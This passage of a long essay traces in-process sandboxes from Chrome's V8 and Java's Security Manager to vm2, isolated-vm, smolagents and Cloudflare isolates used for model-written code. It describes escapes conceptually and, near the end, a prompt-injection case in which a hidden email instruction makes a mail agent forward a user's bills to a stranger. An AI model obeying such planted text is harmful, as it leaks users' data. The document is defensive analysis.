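The usual fixes for memory corruption do little for V8. Its developers give a hypothetical example in which a built-in function converts each item in an array to a number. JavaScript lets a page supply its own code for that conversion, and in the example this code shortens the array. The function then writes to a position that no longer belongs to the array, because the programmer assumed the length could not have changed since the last check.

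Writing the function in a memory-safe language such as Rust would probably prevent this. But V8 also compiles JavaScript into machine code while a page is running, and its compilers can rely on the same wrong assumption and leave out a check. The faulty instructions are in the code the compilers produce, so writing the compilers in a safe language would not prevent them. Switching the compilers off would help only partly, because about half of the exploited V8 bugs were elsewhere. Removing the compilers and rewriting the rest of V8 in a safe language could work, but would make demanding programs between 1.5 and 10 or more times slower.

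The V8 sandbox is built on the assumption that attackers will corrupt V8's memory, and it is meant to confine the damage. V8 keeps JavaScript objects in a reserved region of one terabyte. Objects in this region store locations as 40-bit distances from its start instead of full memory addresses. Because 2⁴⁰ bytes is one terabyte, any number that an attacker writes there still points inside the region. For anything outside the region, an object holds a position in a table that the attacker can't change, and V8 looks up the real address there. The sandbox slows typical workloads by about 1% or less.

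The team had several reasons not to make the sandbox the last boundary. It works purely in software, because no suitable processor feature was available, and it shares a process with the code it protects. All the code outside the region has to distrust every value it reads from inside. For example, if that code allocates memory based on an item count stored in the region, an attacker can falsify the count and corrupt memory outside. Chromium's *V8 Sandbox* also assumes that an attacker can read memory beyond the region through hardware flaws such as Spectre, so the design aims only to prevent writes. In 2024 the developers wrote that the sandbox still had problems to solve before it became a strong security boundary.

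They do expect bugs in the V8 sandbox to be easier to prevent than bugs in V8 itself. Most of the sandbox bugs found by 2024 were simple mistakes, such as a missing length check, which existing tools can catch. The sandbox is also easy to test. A special build gives the tester full control of the sandbox's memory region, and any write outside that region counts as a failure. Java's in-process sandbox had no other sandbox around it, but according to Groß in *Sandboxing V8*, an attacker who starts from V8 now needs a V8 flaw, an escape from the V8 sandbox and an escape from Chrome's process sandbox.

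### What Google pays for each step

Google pays outside researchers who report flaws, and the amounts give a rough idea of how hard each step is. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) lists the amounts introduced in October 2026. The figure for a full chain comes from SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*, which covers the previous revision, in April 2026.

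| What the researcher reports | Reward |
|---|---|
| Bad write or use of freed memory in a renderer | Up to $8,000 |
| Flaw in the V8 sandbox | $5,000 |
| Controlled read or crash in the browser, graphics or network process | $4,000 |
| Controlled write | Up to $20,000 |
| Full chain of flaws that takes over Chrome | Up to $250,000 |

A full chain earns about 31 times the top reward for a renderer flaw. The gap was smaller in 2024, when SC Media's *Google beefs up Chrome bug bounty program* reported maximum rewards of $55,000 for running code inside a sandboxed process and $250,000 for running it outside the sandbox.

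The gap between the rewards for a single flaw and a full exploit chain has widened because rewards for single flaws fell. In April, Google cut the base reward for memory flaws to $500 after a surge of reports produced with AI tools, and some rewards fell to a tenth of their earlier level. In October, it raised the base to $2,000. The maximum for a full chain stayed the same throughout. The rewards therefore reflect the supply of reports and Google's budget as well as difficulty.

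Google had paid that maximum in 2025 for an escape through Mojo, Chrome's system for messages between processes. Security Affairs' *Chrome sandbox escape nets security researcher $250,000 reward* reported that Google's reward panel called the cause "a very complex logic bug" and that the researcher's exploit worked 70 to 80% of the time.

### What AI did to the supply of flaws

In early 2026 Google's Chrome team built an agent that used Gemini to search the browser's code, and it found the 13-year-old flaw. The team then added other models and a knowledge base of Chrome's past vulnerabilities and code changes. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 releases combined.

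The first release of Chrome 149 contained a record 429 fixes, up from 127 in the first release of Chrome 148 a month earlier, according to *Google Patches 429 Chrome Vulnerabilities in Major Browser Update* (Security Boulevard, 2026). The numbers stayed high over the summer. Google (2026) listed 327 fixes for Chrome 152. *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (Markovic, 2026) reported that one of the 230 fixes in Chrome 153 was for a flaw that attackers were already exploiting.

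AI tools have also made it quicker to build complete attacks. The security company Calif joined five flaws into a chain, using Gemini, Claude and Codex for most of the work. This took three months part-time and earned $117,000 in rewards, according to Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I*. Another company, XBOW, used an OpenAI model to build a full chain in six days, and Google paid $250,000 for it (Cubbins, 2026, *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*). If one tool can find every link of a chain, the 30% and the 10% in the illustration rise together.

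Google argues that each flaw it fixes is one fewer for attackers. That is true of any single flaw, but it is harder to tell whether the total is shrinking, because programmers keep changing the code. The known zero-days are little evidence either way. By early November, Chrome had had as many as in all of 2025, although Google had fixed several times as many flaws.

Chrome's source code is public, so attackers can study a fix before every user has it. Google needs only a day or two to assess a flaw and repair, test and release a fix, but the update doesn't take effect until the user restarts the browser. With Chrome 153, Google moved to a new release every two weeks, and its *Fresher features, faster fixes* presents this partly as a way to shorten the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users. Google is also developing a way to replace renderers and other child processes with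 updated versions while Chrome is running, which is possible because they are separate processes.

### Is the comparison with Java fair?

Attack counts alone don't give a fair comparison between Chrome and Java. Chrome has downloaded its updates silently since 2008, whereas Oracle issued scheduled Java fixes every four months, and many users were slow to install them. Google can also afford far more scrutiny. In 2025 it paid just over $3.7 million to more than 100 researchers for Chrome flaws alone, according to SecurityWeek (2026). Attackers also tend to use whatever is easiest, which for some years was Java, so Java's share of attacks partly reflected how hard the alternatives were.

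Comparing V8 with Chrome's process sandbox is more useful because both come from the same company, with the same updates and bounty programme. Despite that money and speed, attackers have repeatedly broken V8, and after each break they still had to get out of the renderer. This suggests that better maintenance alone would not have saved Java's sandbox. The parallel is loose, however, because V8's flaws mostly corrupt memory, while Java's were more often mistakes about permissions.

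A case from Samsung phones comes closer to an experiment, because a system service there decoded images from strangers, as Chrome does, but in its own process with no sandbox around the decoder. Charrier and colleagues describe attackers who needed only one memory flaw in the decoder to reach every photo and video on the phone. They point out that the design broke Google's Rule of Two, which says code should never combine untrusted input, a memory-unsafe language and high privileges. In Chrome, a similar flaw in an image decoder would have left the attacker inside a sandboxed renderer.

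Architecture can therefore explain why one flaw usually gives an attacker less in Chrome than it did in Java, where most of the public exploits that Holzinger and colleagues collected gave the attacker all of the user's permissions. It can't explain how many flaws there are, how long they remain unfixed or how many people look for them.

The effects of these factors also multiply, so nobody can assign each a fixed share of the credit. If faster patching halves the time that each flaw in the illustration is usable, the chance that an attacker has both falls from 3% to 0.75% (0.15 × 0.05). With one boundary, the same improvement would only halve the risk. That would have helped Java's users in 2012, but each remaining complete bypass would still have exposed all their files.

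## 2017 to 2026: Java retires the Security Manager

While Google kept adding boundaries around the code in Chrome, Oracle gave up on running untrusted Java code in the browser and then removed the sandbox built to contain it.

Java's maintainers usually deprecate a feature, warning programmers to stop using it, before they remove it. *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets* (Race, 2025) describes the end of applets as a ten-year project that began in 2016. The work included rewriting thousands of Java's own tests that depended on applets.

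| Java version | Year | What the maintainers did |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2017 | Deprecated the applet library |
| 11 | 2018 | Dropped the browser plug-in that ran applets from Oracle's version |
| 17 | 2021 | Announced that the applet library and the Security Manager would both go |
| 18 | 2022 | Stopped programs from installing a Security Manager unless the user had allowed it at start-up |
| 24 | 2025 | Disabled the Security Manager permanently |

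On Java 24, anyone who tries to switch on the Security Manager gets an error message, and the program doesn't start. The maintainers deleted the code that did the checking but kept the old methods so that libraries written for them would still run. A call to doPrivileged now only runs the block of code it receives. The Security Manager's checking methods always deny permission. Mullan and Buckley preferred this to always granting it, which would have left programs that relied on the checks insecure without anybody noticing.

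New threads also stopped saving their creator's security context. According to OpenJDK's *Implement JEP 486*, developers who have had to trace memory leaks to this little-known feature will welcome the change. Java 24 dropped a mechanism that worked only with a Security Manager and let a program download and run code from another machine. Mullan and Buckley expected to delete more than 50,000 lines of code in all, including tests that checked whether particular sandbox escapes still worked.

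The removals since then have been smaller. For Java 25, Mullan's *Deprecate security permission classes for removal* listed seven kinds of permission that no longer had a purpose. It left out AllPermission, which grants everything, because server software such as WildFly uses it for its own purposes. Java 26, released in March 2026, removed the applet library, and OpenJDK's *JDK 26 Release Notes* add the permission for network connections to those due for removal. None of the nine main changes in Inside Java's *The Arrival of Java 27!* (2026) concerns the Security Manager. Versions before Java 24 still include it, and updates to Java 8 still support applets, though few people have a browser old enough to run them.

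### Oracle's reasons

OpenJDK, the project through which Oracle and others develop Java, distinguished in its 2021 proposal between two threats that the Security Manager was supposed to address: malicious code, especially from the network, and accidental flaws in code that the user had chosen to run.

The first threat had receded because Java no longer ran applets. The maintainers argued that the Security Manager was almost impossible to use well against the second.

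Java's permissions could only grant access, not deny it. Suppose Ana wanted to stop a photo program from reading files outside her photo folder. She couldn't write a rule that allowed everything except reading other files. She had to grant access to the photo folder and then list everything else the program did, such as saving thumbnails or contacting a printer. If she missed one item, that feature failed. OpenJDK called this a brittle permission model.

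Libraries made the list longer. If the photo program used a library that downloaded maps, stack inspection would check both the library and the program that called it. Ana would have to let the whole program contact the map server, although only the library needed to. The library's author could prevent this with doPrivileged, but using it safely took more study than most developers were willing to give. Many developers gave up, and Mullan and Buckley report that most of the few applications that enabled the Security Manager made it largely pointless by granting their code every permission.

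The checks could also slow programs down unacceptably, so Java had always left the Security Manager off for programs started from the command line.

OpenJDK knew of only a handful of applications and frameworks that came with a policy file. Java 17 began printing warnings that the Security Manager would be removed, but Mullan and Buckley saw hardly any discussion of the warnings. Several projects that still supported the Security Manager, including the web server Tomcat and the build tool Ant, dropped that support.

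OpenJDK also checked the Security Manager against a list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses of 2020 and found that it could not address 19 of them. Many modern attackers send malicious data to a legitimate program. For example, an XML document can make the program reading it fetch another file or contact another machine. Java's maintainers added controls to the XML library itself to deal with this. The Security Manager also could not stop speculative-execution attacks such as Spectre.

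The figure of 19 is weaker evidence against the Security Manager than it seems, because a mechanism that can't prevent a flaw may still limit what an attacker does after exploiting it. The Security Manager's defenders claimed this as its main benefit.

The Security Manager had to be useful enough to justify its upkeep. Java's maintainers had to look after the existing permission checks and design every new feature with the Security Manager in mind. They wanted to spend that time on protections that more people would use.

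Neither proposal gives the escapes of 2012 and 2013 as a main reason, so bypasses don't fully explain why Oracle deprecated the Security Manager. The escapes probably mattered indirectly, by giving browser makers a reason to drop the plug-in. The scattered checks that gave attackers their openings also took a lot of work to maintain. But even without any bypasses, the Security Manager would have been hard to configure, and few people would have switched it on.

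### Walls inside Java and a fence around it

Oracle's alternative has two main parts. Inside the Java runtime, the maintainers have strengthened the boundaries between modules, which are groups of packages that declare which of their contents other code may use. Ordinary code can no longer reach most of the library's internal classes through reflection, which helps because many of the old exploits relied on restricted classes. But module boundaries don't restrict which files running code may open.

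Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* recommends controlling access to files and networks with containers, virtual machines, or operating-system features such as Apple's App Sandbox and Linux's seccomp filters. Any of these can stop a Java program from sending data over the network. Mullan and Buckley add that they never recommended the Security Manager for sandboxing whole applications, and that the operating-system tools are more widely used and easier to learn than the Security Manager.

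These tools apply to the whole process. If Ana's photo program needs the network for its maps, the kernel lets every library in the program use the network. The Security Manager could in principle give the map library a connection and refuse one to the library that resizes pictures. Oracle offered no replacement for this per-library control.

### Least privilege for libraries

Most Java programs are built largely from other people's libraries. In *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*, Firmstone argued that such libraries should not have free access to a user's files or be able to send information about the user over the network. Restricting a library's permissions would also limit the damage if it had a flaw.

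Peter Firmstone, an Australian developer, had been using the Security Manager in this way for four years. He agreed with many of the complaints about it. Writing a policy by hand was so difficult that most developers gave up, and those who persevered found that their programs had become slow. He also accepted that flaws in XML parsing and serialization had broken Java's original sandbox.

Firmstone's answer was better tools, including one that recorded every permission a program needed while somebody used it normally. The developer then read the list and deleted anything suspicious. If a library had been reporting statistics to an unfamiliar address, for instance, the developer could remove that permission to stop it from connecting. In a longer article, Firmstone estimated that a program with 250,000 lines of code would need a policy of about 1,000 lines. He also blamed the slowness on the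 way Java read its policies, not on stack inspection, and had written a faster replacement.

This makes the Security Manager look more practical than OpenJDK's account does, but the method has limits. The tool captures only what the program does during the recording, so a feature that people use once a year may fail when they need it. Somebody also has to read those 1,000 lines and recognise any that shouldn't be there.

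Firmstone compared Oracle's plan to a castle with a moat and no defences inside, because an attacker who got into the Java process through any flaw would have access to all its passwords and certificates. Splitting a program into several processes would restore some separation, but he objected that this was inefficient, particularly for servers with many users. Chrome's developers had accepted a similar loss of efficiency.

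Pressler (2021), in *JEP411*, replied for Oracle with his own building analogy. If the choice is between a fence with cameras and a lock on every room, pointing out that both would be safer than one doesn't help. Oracle couldn't afford everything and thought the money would do more good elsewhere. Pressler added that removing the Security Manager could hardly weaken Java's security in general, because almost nobody used it, even for the most sensitive applications.

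Neither side had much firm evidence about how many people that was. Pressler relied on a lack of policies and objections. Firmstone answered that companies, governments and armed forces don't advertise how they protect their systems, which is true but gives no reason to think that many of them used this method. Firmstone (2023) later accepted, in *PrivilegedAction et al and JEP411*, that Oracle's stronger internal boundaries were bringing some of the same benefits to people who had never used the Security Manager, but he still thought removing it was a mistake.

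Pressler's argument is a convincing defense of Oracle's budget decision, but it was less help to people whose products depended on the Security Manager. Mathieu (2024), in *New candidate JEP*, wrote on behalf of Kestra, a company whose software runs automated workflows. Kestra supplied more than 500 plug-ins, and its customers could add their own. It used the Security Manager to stop plug-ins from starting processes or threads, shutting down the runtime, or reading files outside their working directory. Mathieu asked for a simple replacement, a block of code where those actions would fail.

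Buckley (2024), in *JEP proposed to target JDK 24*, classed blocking attempts to shut down the runtime as a form of intercepting calls to Java's library. The maintainers had already declined to support such interception after building prototypes and concluding that people wanted too many different things from it. Mullan and Buckley instead published a short program that rewrites other code as it loads, replacing each attempt to shut down the runtime with an error. Java calls such a program an agent, but the term is unrelated to AI agents.

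### Elasticsearch and OpenSearch build their own

Elasticsearch, a search engine that companies run on their own servers, was one of the few applications that used the Security Manager with its own policy. In December 2021, a flaw called Log4Shell in a logging library used by many Java programs let attackers run their own code on servers around the world. Elastic, its developer, credited the Security Manager with preventing attackers from running their code through supported versions of Elasticsearch on a recent Java. Firmstone had this kind of accident in mind, where a program that the user trusts contains a flaw in somebody else's library.

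Elastic replaced the Security Manager with a system called entitlements. When Elasticsearch starts, a Java instrumentation agent adds checks to sensitive methods in Java's library, such as those that open files or network connections. Each plug-in comes with a policy listing what its modules may do. The check is based on the module that made the call and ignores the rest of the call stack.

That solves the problem with Ana's map library, because the program that calls the library no longer needs permission to use the network. It also gives up stack inspection's protection, so a module that is allowed to open files can become a confused deputy and open them for a module that isn't.

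OpenSearch, which Amazon created from Elasticsearch's code in 2021, combined two kinds of restriction in version 3.0. On Linux, the operating system's service manager restricts which system calls and files the whole server can use. Inside the server, an agent intercepts operations on files and network connections and checks them against policies much like the Security Manager's. The service manager's limits still apply if an attacker gets past the agent, and the agent can distinguish one plug-in from another.

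Both systems are meant to contain a flawed or badly behaved plug-in that an administrator chose to install, a much milder threat than an applet written by an attacker. Mullan and Buckley warn that truly malicious code had countless ways around the Security Manager's interception of library calls. There is little reason to expect a smaller set of interception points to do better.

### Microsoft had already left

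Microsoft's .NET Framework, a rival to Java, had a similar mechanism called Code Access Security. It also relied on stack inspection, and its Assert call did roughly what doPrivileged did in Java.

Microsoft eventually stopped supporting Code Access Security as a security boundary and left it out of .NET Core, released in 2016 as the successor to the .NET Framework. Unlike Oracle, Microsoft came close to saying officially that it withdrew its sandbox because it was broken. In its guidance for developers moving to .NET Core, Microsoft said there were too many cases in which code could gain privileges it shouldn't have, and recommended virtual machines, containers and separate user accounts instead.

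Pressler cited .NET as one of the platforms whose developers had rejected Java's approach after long experience. He also named WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that browsers and servers can run, but WebAssembly does sandbox code inside a process. It keeps each program within its own region of memory and lets it reach files or the network only through functions that the host program supplies. Its designers kept the in-process sandbox but avoided permissions that depend on the call stack and the huge shared library that Java had to guard.

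## 2013 to 2026: JavaScript and Python sandboxes, and their return in agent frameworks

WebAssembly gives a program almost nothing and lets the host add functions. Most people who built in-process sandboxes for Python and JavaScript instead started with the whole language and tried to block the dangerous parts. They ran into much the same trouble as Java's maintainers.

### Python and pysandbox

In 2010 a developer called Tav wrote a Python sandbox that hid sensitive attributes from untrusted code, and challenged Python's core developers to break it. The sandbox was quickly broken. Victor Stinner thought the idea was worth saving and published his own version, pysandbox, that June. He gave it up after three years of work and explained why in *The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013).

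The untrusted code ran in the ordinary Python interpreter, next to the trusted program. Stinner blocked whatever could give the untrusted code access to the trusted program. After three months someone found that untrusted code could alter the dictionary where Python keeps its built-in functions, and so tamper with the sandbox's own built-in functions. He blocked the usual ways of removing a dictionary entry, and then had to block another method that could change the same dictionary.

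In 2013 a security challenge exposed two more flaws in pysandbox in less than a day. pysandbox had blocked the functions that open files, on the assumption that nothing else would read one. But when Python's compiler finds a syntax error, it prints the offending line, and untrusted code could use this to read files from the disk line by line.

The other flaw came from introspection, the features that let a running program examine itself. A Python error carries a record of the call stack, the method calls in progress when the error occurred. Untrusted code could follow that record from frame to frame until it reached one belonging to the trusted program, and read that program's variables. Python thus let untrusted code read the call stack, which Java's runtime used to decide what such code could do.

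Stinner fixed both flaws, but every fix removed something from the language. Code in the sandbox could no longer delete a dictionary entry in the normal way, and the host could not safely pass it arbitrary objects. He concluded that pysandbox was useless for anything much more complex than a sum. The sandbox also depended on the entire interpreter being correct, and two of the interpreter's source directories held more than 126,000 lines of C.

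Other Python developers agreed. Coghlan (2013), replying to Stinner, pointed to Java's many vulnerabilities and wrote that the only mechanisms he even remotely trusted were platform-level ones, such as Linux's access controls. Python's creator, van Rossum (2013), praised Stinner for publishing a negative result.

Even so, another developer revived the idea by proposing a restricted Python with a short list of permitted modules. Stinner (2016), in *Challenge*, objected that the list was a poor guide to how much code an attacker could reach. Access to text strings alone exposed about 20,000 lines of C.

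His advice at the top of the pysandbox repository was to "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite". PyPy, an alternative version of Python, offered one way to do this. A trusted program starts a special copy of PyPy in a separate process, which can run any untrusted Python code. That process can't perform input or output directly, so it has to send each request to the trusted program, which either carries it out or refuses, much as Chrome's browser process does for a renderer.

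### vm2 and the wall of proxies

Node.js runs JavaScript outside the browser, mostly on servers. For years the usual way to run untrusted code in it was vm2, a library by Patrik Simek. By 2023 more than 200,000 projects on GitHub used vm2 (Vonblankenburg, 2023, *The indomitable maintainer spirit versus the indifferent cruelty of JavaScript*).

vm2 starts with a feature of Node.js that creates a new context, with its own copies of JavaScript's basic objects. As cmdresearch, in *JS Sandbox Fundamentals*, explains, this isn't enough once the two sides exchange anything. A JavaScript object keeps links to the context it came from. By following them, code can reach the function that created the object, and from there a function that turns text into running code. If the object came from the host program, the new code runs as part of the host.

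vm2 therefore never hands over an object itself. It makes a proxy, a stand-in that intercepts every attempt to read, change or call the original. If the untrusted code asks the proxy for one of the object's properties, it gets another proxy. The same happens in the other direction, when the host receives something from the sandbox.

This works only if vm2 wraps every object on every route across the boundary, and JavaScript has many routes. Objects cross as arguments, as return values, inside errors, and in the results of asynchronous operations. Node.js also passes some objects without going through vm2's code. One of the main contributors told users that vm2's accumulated problems arose because Node.js intercepted calls from the sandbox, so their arguments never got a proxy.

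Simek discontinued the project in July 2023, after eight security advisories in a year, seven of them within four months. He wrote that he faced "an escape so complicated that fixing it seems impossible", and that it wasn't the only one. He recommended a different library, isolated-vm.

In late October 2025 Simek changed his mind and resumed work on vm2 under the title "Resurrection", as heise's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* reported, without saying what had changed since 2023. The first critical flaw followed in January 2026. The severity scores below are out of 10.

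| Published in 2026 | Severity | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| January | 9.8 | Filtering one kind of promise covers the other kind too |
| 4 May | 9.8 | The repair for a flaw from 2023 closed every version of it |
| May | 9.8 | Untrusted code has no route to the host through WebAssembly |
| 5 May | Critical | Limits on a sandbox also bind a sandbox created inside it |
| 12 June | 9.8 | Promises from a new WebAssembly feature get the usual treatment |
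| 17 August | 9.9 | vm2 has cleaned every part of an error that comes from the host |

A promise is an object that stands for a result that isn't ready yet. vm2 filtered the results of its own promises before untrusted code saw them, but in January it turned out that it didn't filter the results of JavaScript's built-in promises. The fix was a few lines long. The May flaws include a second escape through promises, described in *CVE-2026-24120* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities. They also include an escape that needed no help from the host program, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-26956*.

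Sinha (2026) reported in *vm2* that untrusted code could bypass the host's restrictions if the host allowed nested sandboxes. The code could load vm2 itself, even when the host had forbidden it to load anything, and then create an inner sandbox with whatever permissions it chose. Fixing this took several attempts. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* describes an early check that rejected configurations that allowed nesting but explicitly forbade loading modules. The check missed configurations that left out the module setting, and a later check missed those that set it to an empty list.

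The June flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-47210* (2026), affected only Node.js versions with the new WebAssembly feature. Two other escapes on GitLab's list worked on Node.js 26. The first was possible because an earlier fix had not covered another way of getting the same kind of promise. Updating Node.js could therefore make an unchanged copy of vm2 less safe. In the August case, described in OSV's *GHSA-m283-3h24-438v* (2026), the project's documentation listed a protection that the code didn't provide.

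GitLab lists about 45 vm2 advisories for 2026. That count overstates the number of escapes, since some need an unusual configuration and others only crash the host or use up its memory. More people were probably looking for flaws, too, but several advisories describe bypasses of earlier fixes, which are harder to explain by extra attention alone.

An older description of vm2 claimed that it was immune to all known attacks. Its maintainers now warn users that researchers continuously find new escapes and will likely find more. They recommend vm2 mainly for code from fairly trusted sources, such as vetted plug-in authors, with other protections around it, and strongly recommend an alternative for code from strangers.

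### Why agents brought the design back

An agent framework can have a model make tool calls one at a time, or let it write a short program that makes several. Suppose Ana wants the total of last year's forty electricity bills. The model can read each bill through a separate call and add up the forty numbers itself, or it can write a loop that fetches the bills, adds them up and returns only the total to the model.

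The framework then needs somewhere to run the program. The obvious place is its own process, which is already running and has the tools loaded as ordinary functions. The program can pass objects to them directly instead of converting the objects into messages for another process. Browser makers saw the same advantages in Java's sandbox in 1995, but the untrusted code now comes from a model.

n8n, a popular program for automating work across online services, shows what can go wrong. Its users write expressions, small pieces of JavaScript, in the settings of a workflow, and many now use it to build agents. In December 2025 n8n disclosed a flaw with a severity of 9.9. It had treated expressions as cut off from the underlying runtime, but an expression could reach the runtime and take over the n8n process.

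n8n added checks, and in February 2026 it disclosed a way around them. One check assumed that the name of a property would always be text. n8n's developers had declared as much in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, but TypeScript enforces such declarations only before the program runs. An attacker could supply a different kind of value at run time.

In January the security company JFrog had reported two more escapes. n8n's JavaScript filter checked expressions for dangerous names only where programmers normally write them, so it missed an obsolete statement that allows the same access in another form. Its Python filter blocked forbidden attributes in the source code, but Python can also look up attributes through its text-formatting features, and since version 3.10 some errors carry a reference to the object that caused them. Stinner had run into the same problem with errors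 more than ten years earlier.

Only users with permission to edit workflows could exploit the four flaws. That is less reassuring in a company where many employees share one installation, because n8n usually stores the keys to all the services it connects.

Hugging Face, which hosts and develops open AI models, took more care with smolagents, its library for agents that act by writing Python. Its local interpreter doesn't give the model's code to ordinary Python at all. It reads the program's structure and carries out each operation itself, and an operation that the developers haven't defined causes an error. The program can import only modules on a list, and a cap on the number of operations stops endless loops. (An interpreter built like this can also track where each value came from, which some agent designs use against prompt injection.)

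Even so, Hugging Face's documentation says that no local Python sandbox can be completely secure. For example, a program could use an approved image library to fill the disk with pictures. The documentation also warns that a determined attacker or a malicious model might find a way out, and it recommends containers or remote machines for strong isolation. In 2025 researchers found an escape from the local interpreter, which Hugging Face fixed.

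The smolagents interpreter makes accidents less likely, and many people run it on tasks where accidents are the main worry, so I don't think agent developers are careless to use it. It becomes a problem when the agent also reads web pages, because a stranger can then influence the code.

### A separate heap

V8, the JavaScript runtime in Chrome and Node.js, provides the strongest evidence against dismissing in-process sandboxes. It can run several isolates in one process, each with its own heap (the memory that stores a program's objects) and its own copies of the built-in functions. An object in one isolate can't refer to an object in another, so the routes that vm2 had to guard one by one don't exist unless the host builds them.

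isolated-vm, the library that Simek recommended, gives untrusted code an isolate of its own. The code starts without files, network access or any of the host's objects. Staicu (2026), in *GHSA-864f-rcv7-6rh4*, lists several agent and automation projects that rely on it, including Mastra, which uses it to run code that models write to combine tools. Two others, Budibase and Directus, moved to it from vm2.

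In August 2026 Staicu's company, Endor Labs, found a way out of isolated-vm as well. The flaw was in the C++ code that copies values between isolates, not in V8's separation of them. To transfer a list of memory buffers, this code went through the list once to check that each item was a buffer and again to move the items. But the list belonged to the untrusted side, and reading an item in JavaScript can run code, so the second pass could receive something other than the buffer that had been checked. Staicu's team used this to take control of the host process's execution, starting from a single shared reference.

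The fix prevents any JavaScript from running during the copy, which removes the cause instead of adding another check. Staicu still considers isolated-vm the best option of its kind. But I think he goes too far when he says the operating system enforces its boundary. The isolate shares a process with the host, so the kernel gives both the same permissions, and a single memory error in the copying code was enough to cross the boundary.

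WebAssembly confines programs compiled from languages such as C and Rust in a similar way. This works only if the compiler that turns WebAssembly into machine code keeps every read and write inside the program's own region of memory.

Compilers have bugs. In October, The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reported two in the compiler used by Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly outside browsers. One affected only ARM processors.

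A wide interface can also undo the benefit. Pyodide is the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, and several products use it to run Python from users or models. Running Python inside WebAssembly nominally follows Stinner's advice, but Pyodide by default lets Python code call JavaScript, so the code can potentially reach whatever the surrounding JavaScript program can reach. At the DEF CON security conference in August, researchers presented Pyodide sandbox flaws that affected seven products and could expose sensitive resources on the host, according to Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*.

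### Cloudflare's isolates for AI-written code

Cloudflare had been running customers' JavaScript in isolates for years. In September 2025 it began offering isolates for code written by models, under the name Code Mode. Cloudflare argued that models write ordinary code better than tool calls because their training data contains far more of it.

A developer's agent turns its tools into JavaScript functions and shows the model their descriptions. The model writes a program that calls these functions. Cloudflare runs the program in a new isolate, which has no general access to the internet, and discards the isolate afterward. The functions run outside the isolate, where the passwords and keys they need are kept. For example, if Ana's agent may search her calendar, its program gets a function for doing so. The program never holds the key to the calendar service, so it can't leak the key.

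Speed makes this practical. In March 2026, when it opened the underlying service to more customers, Cloudflare said that an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory, while a typical container takes hundreds of milliseconds and hundreds of megabytes. Suppose an agent runs 40 short programs during a task. Starting a new container for each at 500 milliseconds would add 20 seconds, while starting isolates at 5 milliseconds each would add 0.2 seconds. The saving is smaller if the agent keeps one container for the whole task, but then each program can access what the previous ones left behind.

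Cloudflare sells the service and chose the comparison, but isolates certainly start faster than containers. A container has to start a process and set up an isolated environment for it, while a new isolate starts inside a process that is already running.

The company doesn't rely on the isolate alone. It has said that V8 is a more complicated thing to defend than a virtual machine, and it has added several layers:

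- Linux restrictions around the whole process block the file system and direct network access, so an attacker who breaks out of V8 still needs another flaw.
- Cloudflare groups customers by how much it trusts them and keeps the groups in separate processes. It can move a suspicious program into a process of its own.
- The clock that a program sees stands still while the program is computing, which makes Spectre attacks harder.
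- It uses the V8 sandbox that Google built for Chrome, and adds processor features that can often stop one isolate from reading another's memory.
- It installs V8's security fixes within hours.

Few companies could copy all of this. A start-up that puts isolated-vm in its agent framework gets the separate heap and probably none of the rest.

Isolates are also limited to running JavaScript and WebAssembly, but a coding agent usually needs a shell, a compiler and the project's own test programs, which require a normal operating system. Cloudflare offers containers for that kind of work.

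### Filtering a language and granting functions

Some notation helps show the difference between vm2 and an isolate. Let *G* be the set of things the host initially gives untrusted code, and *R*(*G*) the set of everything the code can reach from them by using the language. The sandbox is safe only if *R*(*G*) contains nothing dangerous, because attackers explore all of *R*(*G*), not just the things the programmer listed in *G*.

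When a sandbox filters a rich language, *R*(*G*) starts out huge, and the developers remove paths one at a time. A new version of the language can unintentionally add more. When a host creates an empty environment, *R*(*G*) starts with only the environment's own harmless objects and grows when the host grants a function. Forgetting to remove a path leaves a security hole, whereas forgetting to grant a function only breaks a feature, and somebody complains.

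But a short list of functions doesn't guarantee that *R*(*G*) is small. In *SCI sandboxing on JS host considered unsafe*, Borkent describes a Clojure interpreter he wrote that lets a host choose which functions untrusted code may call. One of the default functions reads an item from an array. In JavaScript, it can also read any property of any value, so untrusted code can use it to reach the function that turns text into code, and through that the whole runtime.

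Host libraries cause similar trouble because they were written for trusted programs. Cappos, Dadgar and colleagues had already observed in *Retaining Sandbox Containment Despite Bugs in Privileged Memory-Safe Code* that standard libraries are hard to secure because they often have to perform low-level operations that the sandbox forbids to other code. Several of the 2026 vm2 advisories fit this description. Even if a host allowed only the Node.js cryptography module, untrusted code could use it to load machine code into the host process. The database module allowed the same thing. vm2 had made both modules read-only, but their functions were confused deputies because they still ran with the host's authority.

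Newer designs try to avoid granting whole modules. *secure-eval-worker* (Collina, 2026) is a Node.js library that gives untrusted code its authority through individual functions supplied by the host. The code runs in a separate worker with few permissions and limited resources, and communicates with the host through a protocol designed for a hostile worker. The library is too recent to have much of a track record.

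Which functions the host grants still matters more than how neatly it grants them. If Ana's framework grants a function that reads any file by its path, the program can read keys.txt even from inside a perfect isolate. A function that returns one electricity bill by its number is much safer. But some useful functions are risky however narrow they are. An agent that answers Ana's mail needs a function that sends mail. If a hidden instruction in a message causes the model to forward her bills to a stranger, its program will send them with a call the host allows.

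## 2023 to 2026: limits in the model's training and in permission rules

When a hidden instruction directs Ana's agent to forward her bills to a stranger, only the model can detect that the instruction came from someone else's email, and only the agent framework can pause so that Ana can check the address. Most people in Prasakis's survey ran their agents without a sandbox, so these two layers were their only defence.

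### Training a model to rank its instructions

A model receives text from several sources. The company that built the agent writes a system message with standing instructions, Ana types her request, and tools return web pages, files and emails. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to rank these sources in that order and, when two instructions conflict, to follow the one from the higher-ranked source.

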